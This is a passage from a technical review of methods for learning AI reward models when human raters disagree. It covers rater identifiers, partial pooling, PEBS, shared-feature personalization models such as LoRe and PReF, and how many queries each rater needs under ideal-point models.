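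Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, works without rater identifiers. It gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score, and the range is wider where answers conflict. On the jailbreak pairs, judging each reply by the low end of its range cut the rate at which one version of the model preferred the harmful reply from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A wide range is a useful sign that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't identify what, because the paper counts both a rater's random error and a difference between raters as hidden context.

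### What linked answers make possible

Linked answers, which the developer knows came from the same person, also matter for learning the average reward. Suppose a quarter of people prefer A to B by 4 units of reward and the rest prefer B by 1. A's average reward is then higher by 0.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 98% of the time and the second group 27%, so A gets only 45% of the answers. This happens because the formula that turns rewards into probabilities levels off for strong preferences, so the quarter who care a great deal affect the total little more than they would if they cared moderately.

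Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can rank options by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Their proof covers any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. They then ask how much a developer gains from knowing something about the raters.

The least informative dataset Shirali and colleagues consider pairs each answer with one other answer from the same person, possibly to a different question. A model trained on such pairs learns the probability that one person would give two particular answers. The same subtraction as before then gives an estimate of how much people differ on a given comparison. In the 70% example, the probability that one person picks A twice is 0.49 if the disagreement is noise and 0.70 if it is taste, so subtracting 0.70² leaves 0 or 0.21. They use the estimate to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization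 (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types, and the corrected version moved towards the options with the highest average reward.

At the other end, they suppose that one member of every user type answers every question. A consistent method is then possible, meaning one that finds the best single policy as the data grow without limit. It uses only the questions on which all types agree. If Δ is a type's reward for A minus its reward for B, the odds that this type picks A are e^Δ. The odds that all types pick A rather than all picking B are the product of the separate odds, or e raised to the sum of the Δs. That sum is the average Δ times the number of types, so the unanimous answers reveal the average difference in reward.

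The drawback is that this method wastes most of the feedback. If the population above consists of four equally common types with gaps of 4, −1, −1 and −1, they answer unanimously only 2.6% of the time, and 73% of those unanimous answers favour A. A budget of 1,000 queries covers 250 questions to all four types, of which six or seven would be usable. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any consistent loss for direct methods like DPO has to discard every question that produced disagreement.

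A developer can avoid this choice by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and relabelling the data with the average. That approach uses all the answers and is consistent, but it requires training and storing more models, and it works only if the separate rewards can be learned.

Shirali and colleagues also tried the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the simulation kept drawing answers for each pair of replies until all three types agreed, which took more answers than the ordinary method. The results therefore don't show whether the unanimity method is better at a fixed budget.

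Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank language models by average utility when each sampled user compares the same two models on the same task d times. Here, Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The obvious approach, which estimates each user's utility gap within its allowed range and averages the estimates, can need a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ². A better estimator needs only about log(1/Δ) repeats, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate.

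The better estimator adds up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W, where W is how many of the d comparisons a model wins, and subtracts the same kind of sum taken up to the number of losses. For a user who picks A with probability 0.70, the true gap in Bradley-Terry scores is 0.85. The estimator averages 0.40 with one answer, 0.60 with two, 0.80 with five and 0.84 with ten. More users remove the random error around these averages, but only repeated answers from the same user can shrink the shortfall. The result depends on knowing in advance how noisy people's choices are, and on that noise being the same for everyone. Otherwise a careful rater with a weak preference would look like a careless one with a strong preference.

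Another way to get linked answers is to have each person rank three or more options, since a ranking of three gives the developer three comparisons known to come from one person. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary comparisons generally don't identify hidden differences between people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same work as an argument for ternary or otherwise richer feedback. An example from the appendix of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why a third option helps. In one population, half the people rank three options B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In another, half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons can tell them apart. Full rankings can, because A is always in the middle in the first population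 and B is in the second.

### Partial pooling

Once answers are linked to raters, a developer no longer has to choose between one estimate for everyone and a separate estimate for each person. Partial pooling takes a weighted mix of the two. For a rater who has given n answers, with W and B as the within-rater and between-rater variances, the rater's own mean gets the weight

n / (n + W/B)

and the group mean gets the rest. The formula compares two errors. A rater's own mean misses their true average with variance W/n, because it rests on only n noisy answers. The group mean misses it with variance B, because the rater isn't the average person. The best mix weights each in inverse proportion to its variance.

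With B = 0.01 and W = 0.04 as before, the ratio W/B is 4. Suppose the group mean is 0.60 and one rater's answers average 0.90.

| Answers from the rater | Weight on own mean | Mixed estimate | Error variance: own mean | Error variance: group mean | Error variance: mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |

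The table treats the group mean as known. With one answer per rater, partial pooling has an error variance only a fifth lower than using the group mean for everyone, and even that gain requires an estimate of W/B from other data. With 100 answers, the rater's own mean is nearly as good as partial pooling. Partial pooling helps most between these extremes. At n = 4, where the rater's own mean and the group mean are equally accurate, its error variance is half that of either one.

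The error variances are averages over raters. The estimate for someone whose tastes really are unusual is too close to the group's, especially if they have answered few questions.

### PEBS

Two people can agree about which options are better and still give them different scores. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. A reward model trained on everyone's data may predict scores that suit neither user. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies partial pooling to the way people use a rating scale.

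PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output for each rater:

rating = slope × model score + offset

The method first fits a slope and an offset to each rater's own ratings by ordinary regression. It then moves both towards their population values, using the partial pooling weight with the fitted line's sampling variance in place of W/n. Raj's reward model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, fine-tuned on PRISM comparisons. The test covered 1,394 PRISM raters with at least six ratings each on a scale of 0 to 100. Each of five rounds held back a fifth of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. The errors below are root mean squared, in points on that scale.

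| Adjustment | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately, and shrinkage adds 1.6 percentage points. The offset matters much more than the slope. Shrinking only the offsets gives a 7.5% reduction, and a gain from offsets remains even if the reward model's scores are shuffled at random. PEBS therefore mostly captures how generous or harsh each rater is. In a stricter test that predicted each rater's later ratings from earlier ones, the reduction was 7.6%.

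Shrinkage helps more when a rater has given few ratings. PEBS beats the common line with five or more ratings per person, while separate lines without shrinkage need 20 to match the common line. With three ratings, PEBS does worse than the common line. The theoretical mix could not be worse on average, but PEBS has to estimate its variances from the data. Its predictions also got worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj recommends a check on minority raters wherever unusual opinions matter to a decision.

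The method reduces error on some other datasets, but not all. Error fell by 9.7% on PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, but by only 1.2% on OASST2, a collection of chatbot conversations, with ratings grouped by author. A formula had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points, but on MultiPref, where answers are ordered categories instead of points on a scale, it predicted 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%. In a test on coherence ratings grouped by prompt instead of by rater, the adjustment more than doubled the error with both Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. P-GenRM, another adaptive method, did better than PEBS on PRISM under a stricter protocol, though it needs extra computation at prediction time.

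PEBS also doesn't improve predictions of which of two options a rater prefers. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with either the common line or PEBS. Raj proves this must happen, because multiplying all scores by a positive slope and adding an offset never changes their order. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope. In the 51/49 example, PEBS could correct how highly each person rates the two responses, but it would still put the same response first for everyone.

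A negative slope wouldn't solve the robot's problem either. It would turn a rater's weights of (2, 1) into (−2, −1), reversing the preference about height as well as the one about distance. The espresso drinker's weights are (−2, 1), so the model has to adjust each feature's weight separately to reach them.

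## Shared features with separate weights for each rater

A model that adjusts every feature's weight separately can serve both the person who fears spills and the espresso drinker. Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model does this with the earlier formula r_h = w_h · φ, where raters share the features φ and each rater has personal weights w_h. In the robot example, a designer supplied the features. Nobody has a complete list of what people look for in a chatbot's reply, so the model has to learn both φ and the weights from raters' answers.

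### Learning features and weights together

A neural network takes in an option and outputs d numbers, which are its features. Alongside the network, the model keeps a table of weights with one row for each of the m raters and one column for each feature. The probability that rater h picks A over B is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_h · (φ(A) − φ(B))))

Training adjusts the network and the table together to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. Each answer changes the shared network and only one row of the table, the row for the rater who gave it. The data therefore have to include rater identifiers, so that the training algorithm can match each answer to its row.

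The two mug owners show what the identifiers add. Suppose both owners compare three kinds of path pair many times. The first column below gives path A's distance and height minus path B's, and the other columns show how often each owner picks path A.

| Difference (distance, height) | Fears spills, weights (2, 1) | Espresso drinker, weights (−2, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 80% | 20% | 50% |
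| (0, 0.5) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 82% | 38% | 60% |

Pooled data contain only the last column. A model that ignores distance and puts a weight of 1 on height predicts 50%, 62% and 62%, so a model can fit the pooled data almost as well without learning about distance.

With rater identifiers, the model has to reproduce the two middle columns, which means score gaps between the paths of 1.4, 0.5 and 1.5 for one person and −1.4, 0.5 and −0.5 for the other. A single feature can't produce both lists, because each person's weight can only scale the same list or flip its signs. Two features can, and the same two would also work for any number of additional raters who care only about distance and height.

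The answers don't determine which two features the model learns. If it used the sum and the difference of distance and height, weights of (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5) would give the same scores. Learned features can therefore be blends with no obvious name, which makes them harder to interpret but doesn't affect predictions.

The developer has to choose d, the number of features. A model with too few can't represent everything that raters disagree about. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many may turn into m independent reward models. Its features would then be of little use for raters outside the training set.

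### Fitting a newcomer's weights

With the network frozen, adapting to a new person means fitting d weights by logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the fitting algorithm can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

Suppose a newcomer answers ten questions in which the paths differ by 0.7 in distance and picks the path farther from the laptop three times. The log-odds are ln(3/7) = −0.85, so the fitted weight on distance is −0.85/0.7 = −1.21. In ten more questions, the paths differ by 0.5 in height and the newcomer picks the higher one seven times, which gives a weight of 0.85/0.5 = 1.69. The model can now predict choices of a kind the newcomer has never faced. If one path is 0.5 farther away and 0.5 higher than the other, the score gap is 0.24 and the predicted probability that the newcomer picks it is 56%.

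If the newcomer had picked the nearer path all ten times, the fit would keep improving as the weight on distance fell towards minus infinity. This happens often with few answers, and a common remedy is to penalize large weights.

### Simulated raters with 13 likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues trained the model on 60,829 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with pairs of chatbot replies, and tested it on another 985. Their network was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model from Google, with its final layer replaced by one with d outputs.

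The researchers simulated the raters. They defined 13 measurable properties of a reply, including its length, its average word length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either liked or disliked each property, so 8,192 different raters were possible. A rater added up the liked properties, subtracted the disliked ones and always picked the reply with the higher total, without the mistakes made by the people in *Memory-Aware* who reversed their own earlier choices. The model received only the raters' choices and had to learn its own features.

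By default, the experiments used 60 training raters, who liked each property with probability 0.7. The test group was 500 other simulated users from the same population. The results below are for a model with 32 learned features.

| Answers from each new user | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model, which treats a new user as an average person and needs no answers from them, scored 62.6%. Adaptation did worse than this with five answers or fewer. Adaptation gained most of its benefit by 30 answers, although the score at that point is uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval of about eight points either way.

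The number of learned features mattered most when raters disagreed a lot. With 32 or more features, the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly fell as the raters' tastes became more varied, while the pooled model's accuracy dropped. The reward-feature model also performed better than the pooled model when the training raters came from a different population than the users, although both models performed worse with this mismatch.

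To get closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated raters with publicly available reward models, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, another collection of chatbot replies. In each round, one reward model served as the new user, with 50 of its answers used for adaptation, and the rest served as raters. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But the researchers had kept only examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test provides little evidence of how much personalisation would help on ordinary questions.

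### Adding raters and answers at the same time

Each time an example came up, training used the answer of one rater chosen at random. Training ran for 6,000 steps of 32 examples, so it used 192,000 answers, an average of 3,200 from each of the 60 raters. At ten seconds per answer, a human rater would need about nine hours to give that many.

Barreto and colleagues also compared 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 training raters. Accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters. However, they also lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters to keep the number of answers per rater roughly constant, so 100 raters gave about five times as many answers in total as 20.

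The experiment shows that more raters and more answers together improve the features. This fits Proposition 1, whose bound shrinks as m grows with n fixed, but it doesn't test the advice to use one answer per rater under a fixed budget. A fixed-budget version would have kept the total at 192,000 answers, with 9,600 from each of 20 raters or 1,920 from each of 100.

Accuracy for the training raters tended to fall as m grew, because the model had to fit more people at once. A developer who serves only those raters may therefore want a different split from one who serves newcomers.

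### Can a pooled model's features be reused?

Barreto and colleagues tried to personalise a pooled reward model by fitting new weights on its existing features. They froze everything except the last layer, which combines 1,024 internal features, and refitted that layer for each of the 500 users. With 10 answers per user, accuracy was 62.9%, hardly different from the 62.6% without adaptation, whereas the reward-feature model reached 70.5%. They suggest that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ.

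The design of the simulated raters helps explain this. A rater likes each property with probability 0.7, so the average weight on each is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because these averages are equal, the network can predict the average preference from little more than the sum of all 13 properties. Predicting the preferences of someone who likes long replies and dislikes adverbs requires separate features for length and adverbs, and pooled training does little to produce them.

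Part of the gap may arise simply because ten answers are far too few to determine 1,024 weights, while the reward-feature model has only 32 to fit.

A related method suggests that a pooled model's features can still be useful. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with 4,096 frozen features from an existing reward model that doesn't distinguish between raters. It uses answers from many identified raters to learn between 2 and 50 weighted sums of these features, and a newcomer's answers then only have to fit the weights on those sums. In the paper's experiments, this predicted newcomers' choices better than a pooled model built on the same features. So the original features contained at least some information about individual tastes, and the identified raters' answers helped to find the few combinations that people disagree about.

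LoRe also requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, so each person's reward is a blend of a few complete reward functions. For the robot, these could be the rewards of the two mug owners. Someone who cares only about height would then be an equal blend of both, but someone with weights of (−3, 1) couldn't be represented. Barreto and colleagues, whose model has no such restriction, consider the loss of flexibility slight.

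### Many raters with few answers each

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets with very different splits. PersonalLLM's users are simulated by blending ten reward models, and its figures are for the setting where tastes vary most. The other two datasets contain real people's choices, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between chatbot replies. Accuracy is measured on new users after the model has adapted to them.

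| Dataset | Split (m × n) | Budget | Answers per newcomer | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 × 45 | 45,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 × 150 | 3,000 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 × 3.8 | about 2,470 | 3.9 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Only the Reddit rows vary the number of answers per rater within one dataset, and the total budget rises with it. Fifty more answers from each rater raised the pooled model's accuracy by 4.3 points and LoRe's by 0.5, with standard deviations of a little over one point. With 20 raters, LoRe apparently gained most of what it could from the first 100 answers per rater. A fixed-budget comparison would need to test whether collecting the extra 1,000 answers from ten new raters would have helped more.

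The PRISM row and the 20 × 100 row have similar budgets but opposite splits. LoRe leads the pooled model by 10 points on PRISM and by 6 in the 20 × 100 row. This difference can't be attributed to the split, because the people, the tasks and the number of adaptation answers also differ. But the PRISM result does show that shared features can be learned from fewer than four answers per rater, provided there are hundreds of raters and a good set of existing features to start from.

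### Should raters answer the same questions?

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, propose the same kind of model, called PReF, and focus on making it easier to train. Because the score multiplies features by weights, training both together can lead to many different solutions, some of them poor.

Their remedy is to start training from a good guess at the weights and features. They put the answers in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each question, then apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table. They use these patterns as starting values, then refine them through ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. When they left out either the starting values or the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

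The method needs several raters to answer the same questions, so dividing the budget also means deciding how much their questions should overlap. With a budget of 1,000 answers, fifty raters could all answer the same 20 questions and fill a 50 × 20 table. Or each could answer 20 different questions, which covers 1,000 questions but leaves 49 of every 50 cells in the table empty. Giving each rater new questions is better for estimating the average preference, but Shenfeld and colleagues consider the problem of learning features poorly defined without overlap.

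The LoRe results suggest that this is too strict, since LoRe worked on PRISM even though PRISM's raters did not answer shared prompts. A likely reason is that LoRe's frozen features already capture which questions pose similar choices, so two people's answers are comparable even when the questions differ. Overlap is probably more valuable if the network has to learn its features from scratch.

Because existing datasets have so little overlap, Shenfeld and colleagues relied mostly on language models to simulate users. One of their datasets has 84 simulated users who each answer the same 100 questions. For another, they used the profiles of 1,500 PRISM participants and simulated 50 users' answers to each question. This produced about 110,000 answers, which fill 3% of the table.

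They also trained on increasing amounts of the PRISM-based data, expecting more users and questions to give better features. Predictions improved, but the total number of answers also grew, so this test doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget either.

PReF also reduces the number of answers needed from a new user by choosing the questions carefully. After each answer, it looks for the question on which the weights that are still plausible give the most different predictions. For example, a robot that had already asked several questions about distance would move on to height. Fifteen answers to questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. On the dataset with 84 simulated users, replies tailored to new users won 77% of comparisons with the original model's replies after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

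Shenfeld and colleagues then tried the features on 28 human volunteers. They used 15 answers from each person to fit that person's weights. In 15 further comparisons per person, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's standard reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). So features learned entirely from simulated raters were of some use for real people. However, the personalised replies were revisions of the standard ones, and the study did not compare them with revisions tailored to somebody else, so some of the gain could come from the revision itself.

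*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) later compared LoRe and PReF directly on PersonalLLM, in the setting with the most varied tastes, and obtained less favourable results for both.

| Method | Training raters | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
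| The study's own method | 95.6% | 95.1% |

LoRe's advantage over the pooled model disappears in this study. The set-up must differ in some important way from that of Bose and colleagues, because the reference model, before any training on the raters' answers, scored about 59% here and 77% in theirs. It isn't clear which result is more typical. PReF scored 13 points lower for newcomers than for training raters, which shows the danger of features that fit the training raters too closely. The drop was only 4 points when tastes varied less.

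### Sharing features between groups

The same structure can help groups that supply few of the answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) assumes that the developer knows each rater's group, and gives each group, instead of each person, its own weights on shared features. The paper compares this with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that fits a separate reward model to each group's answers and then trains the language model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible.

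Separate models work badly for small groups. Apart from a regularisation term, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers from that group. If a minority supplies 50 of 1,000 answers, its bound is about 4.4 times as large as the majority's. In a test on film reviews, where most raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones, MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity only once the minority made up about 20% of the population.

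With shared features, the majority's answers help estimate the minority's rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the minority's part of it. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, with gains particularly where the minority was small. The film-review test varied each group's share of the answers, which is not the same as varying the number of people in the group or the number of questions each person answers.

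Sharing features helps only to the extent that the groups care about the same things. If only the minority cares about the length of a review, the model has to learn both that feature and its weight from the minority's answers.

### Starting from better weights

In the experiments by Barreto and colleagues, adapting with five or fewer answers was worse than not adapting. Partial pooling reduces this problem by keeping each rater's estimates near the group's when answers are few. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the weights with Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a good starting point for adaptation.

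Suppose the robot starts adapting from (0, 1), the average of the two mug owners' weights, and a newcomer picks the nearer of two paths that differ by 0.7 in distance. The model had given the farther path a probability of 0.5. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, changes the weight on distance by (0 − 0.5) × 0.7 = −0.35, so the weights become (−0.35, 1). This one answer moves the distance weight in the right direction, and the height weight, which suits both mug owners, was already right. If adaptation had started from (0, 0), the newcomer would also have had to answer questions about height.

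To find the starting weights, Meta Reward Modeling divides each rater's answers into two parts, adapts the weights to one part in a few steps and measures how well the adapted weights predict the other. It then adjusts the starting weights and the shared features to improve those predictions across raters. The method therefore needs at least two answers per rater and can't use a 1,000 × 1 split.

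Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to raters whose answers the adapted model predicts badly, so that the starting point doesn't suit only people with common tastes. They report better results than competing methods, including for users who are hard to model. With real raters, though, the extra weight is risky because careless answers are also hard to predict. When each person gives only a few answers, training may emphasize noise instead of unusual preferences.

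## How many queries each rater must answer

Any method that gives each rater their own free weights, as Meta Reward Modeling does, needs a minimum number of answers per rater, often more than two. We can find this minimum by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of answers.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose each query returns the exact gap between a rater's scores for two options, which tells us more than the choice a real rater would give. If a given number of exact gaps can't determine the unknowns, the same number of choices can't either, so the limits below are minimums for real data.

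Suppose also that each option comes with p raw measurements, such as ten sensor readings from a robot or the 4,096 internal quantities of LLaMA 7B. Each of the k shared features is a weighted sum of these measurements. A rater's score is then also a weighted sum of the measurements, and its p coefficients are the sum of the k features' coefficients, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature.

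One rater reveals only one blend of the features, even with unlimited queries. From a rater with weights of (2, 1), we could learn twice the distance plus the height, but we couldn't separate the two. The espresso drinker, with weights of (−2, 1), reveals a second blend, and the two blends together let us work out both features. A rater with weights of (4, 2) would add nothing to the first, because that rater's scores are double the first rater's. So learning k features takes at least k raters with linearly independent weights. The simulated raters of Barreto and colleagues liked or disliked 13 properties, so 12 such raters could not reveal all 13.

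In a real population, k raters are rarely enough. If only 5% of people care about a feature, a random group of 10 raters has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 50 has a 92% chance.

The requirement on n comes from the personal weights. Suppose k is 2 and somebody proposes the wrong two features. A rater who has answered two questions can't prove them wrong, because two free weights can almost always reproduce two score gaps. The third answer provides the first check. In general, each rater's first k answers only fix that rater's weights, and the remaining n − k answers test the features. Apart from blends that make the same predictions, k features built from p measurements involve k(p − k) unknown numbers, so

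m × (n − k) ≥ k × (p − k)

With ten raw measurements and two features, the right-hand side is 16.

| Raters (m) | Minimum queries per rater (n) | Total (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 |

With more raters, each one answers fewer queries, but the total rises because every added rater brings k new weights to estimate. Two queries per rater are not enough, however many raters there are. The figures are minimums and are not always sufficient. Because the unknown features and weights are multiplied together, several different sets of features may fit the minimum number of answers, and ruling out the wrong ones can take a few more.

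Theoretical work on learning one representation from many tasks also accounts for noise. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error on a new task by a sum of two terms. In this report's notation, one is proportional to pk/(mn) and the other to k divided by the number of answers from the newcomer. The first term depends on the total budget, not on how it is split. But the result assumes that the tasks' weights vary in all k directions and that each task has enough data of its own, so it doesn't support collecting only one answer per rater.

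### Ideal points and a shared measure of distance

A weighted sum of features implies that more of a feature is always better, or always worse. That isn't true for the participant who wanted a robot to hold spoons about a hand's length away. The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, gives each rater a favourite combination of features, u, and assumes that the rater prefers whichever option is closer to u.

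How close two options are depends on how much each feature counts. With two features, the squared distance between an option x and the ideal is

a(x₁ − u₁)² + 2b(x₁ − u₁)(x₂ − u₂) + c(x₂ − u₂)²

where a and c are the importance of the features and b describes how they interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material changes with the price. For d features, these numbers form a symmetric table M with d(d + 1)/2 different entries.

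Xu and Davenport learned M and u together from one person's choices. Even unlimited noiseless choices determine M only up to a constant multiple, but that multiple doesn't affect the ideal point or the ranking of the options. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to many raters. It assumes that everyone has the same M but a different ideal point, because people tend to agree on which items are similar even when they like different ones.

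The gap between a rater's squared distances to two options x and x′ simplifies to

gap = xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + (x − x′) · v, where v = −2Mu

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a negative gap means the rater prefers x. The first two terms are the same for everyone, while v contains d numbers specific to each rater. With m raters, there are d(d + 1)/2 + dm unknowns. Each exact measurement of a gap gives one equation, so with ten features the requirements are as follows.

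| Raters (m) | Unknowns | Exact measurements per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 105 | 21 |
| 11 | 165 | 15 |
| 55 | 605 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10,055 | 10 or 11 |

Canal and colleagues prove that recovering M and all the ideal points requires at least d measurements from every rater. They also construct a set of questions that meets the minimum total exactly. For d = 10, it uses 66 different items, the fewest that can work. Other sets with the same number of questions can fail because some of their measurements are redundant.

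In the last row, 945 raters could answer 10 questions each and 55 could answer 11. The answers from the 945 would determine only their own ideal points, and all the information about M would come from the other 55 raters. As with shared features, but with d in place of k, each rater's first d answers go to determining their ideal point, and determining M takes 55 more answers in total.

One rater is enough to learn all of M because M affects every rater's choices in full. Learning k features takes at least k raters, since a feature affects only the choices of people who give it some weight. If M is the only target, using one rater requires the fewest measurements, 65. Adding raters reduces each person's workload but raises the total.

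### Why more raters can't replace the missing answers

Adding more raters generally can't make up for too few answers from each, even if the goal is to learn only M and not the individual ideal points. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if each rater gives d or fewer exact measurements, and the items are in general position, then every possible M fits the data, even with infinitely many raters.

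A small case shows why. Take two features, distance from a laptop and height above the table, and a rater who answers two questions. In one, the paths differ only in distance. In the other, they differ only in height, with one path at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, and the exact gap is −0.15. One explanation is that height has an importance of 1 and the rater's ideal height is 0.50:

(0.4 − 0.50)² − (0.9 − 0.50)² = −0.15

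Another is that height has an importance of 4 and the ideal height is about 0.61:

4 × [(0.4 − 0.6125)² − (0.9 − 0.6125)²] = −0.15

Any other importance above zero would also fit the answers, given a suitable ideal height. Asking a thousand more people two such questions each doesn't help, because each person has their own unknown ideal height, and some value of it would make the wrong importance fit their answers.

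The general proof follows the same steps. A wrong table M′ fits one rater's n answers if that rater can be assigned a vector v′ that satisfies n equations, each of which fixes the value of (x − x′) · v′. Since v′ has d entries, a solution always exists when the equations are independent and n ≤ d. Raters' ideal points don't constrain one another, so the argument works for each rater separately.

General position guarantees that the equations are consistent. A set of items is in general position if the differences between the items in any d or fewer pairs are linearly independent, provided the pairs don't form a loop. In a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, the third difference follows from the other two. Wang and colleagues show that almost every finite set of items is in general position.

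The result is discouraging for large models. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so M would have about 8.4 million entries, and a rater's first 4,096 answers would not help estimate them.

### Options that vary in only a few ways

The developer in the small case could replace the question about distance with a second question about height, asking the rater to compare a path at 0.6 with one at 0.4. The gap is 0 if height has an importance of 1 and the ideal is 0.50, and −0.18 if the importance is 4 and the ideal is 0.6125. The rater still answers only two questions, but the two answers together determine the importance of height.

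This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paths in both questions lie along one line and so aren't in general position. The rater's ideal distance no longer matters, so the only two unknowns are the importance of height and the ideal height.

Wang and colleagues extend this to items in a subspace with r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. They prove that a rater whose ideal lies outside the subspace chooses among these items as if the ideal were some point inside it. The problem then reduces to one with r features. With exact measurements and sufficiently varied items, r(r + 1)/2 raters answering r + 1 queries each can provide enough information to determine the part of M that applies to the subspace.

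Each subspace gives linear equations for the entries of M. The remaining step is to solve them together, which recovers the whole table if the subspaces are different enough. A line provides one equation, so ten features need at least 55 lines. Ten of these could vary one feature at a time, and the other 45 could vary two features together to reveal how each pair interacts. One rater with two queries per line would be enough, making 110 exact measurements in total, compared with 605 for 55 raters and items in general position.

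For language models, the subspaces might correspond to categories of items, but Wang and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Their simulated raters gave noisy choices instead of exact measurements, and the items lay on up to 80 random lines in a ten-dimensional space. Two answers per rater were enough for good recovery when each line had many raters. In one experiment, 60 raters per line gave four answers each, for a total of 19,200 answers across 80 lines. The method still worked when items were slightly off the lines, but it could fail when they were far off. Wang and colleagues leave finding such structure in real data to future work.

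### Choices instead of exact measurements

Canal and colleagues also prove a bound for noisy choices, which Wang and colleagues restate. Under their assumptions about the range of M and the ideal points, and with sufficiently varied questions, the squared error in M is at most a constant times

√( (d² + md) / (mn) )

For a fixed n, adding raters lowers the bound only to √(d/n), so it approaches zero only if n also grows. For a fixed budget, the bound rises with m because its numerator grows while its denominator stays constant. The table compares the four splits of 1,000 queries when d is 10 and also lists the variance of the average preference from the earlier example.

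| Split (m × n) | Variance of the average | Answers beyond each rater's first 10 | Bound for M, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.01004 | 990 | 0.33 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.00104 | 900 | 0.45 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.00024 | 500 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.00005 | 0 | 3.18 |

The splits rank in opposite orders for the two targets. The last column is an upper limit, so the actual error may not follow the same order. The limit also assumes that everyone has exactly the same M. If people differ in how much height matters to them, one rater's M differs from the average M, and asking that rater more queries can't remove the difference, as with any other average.

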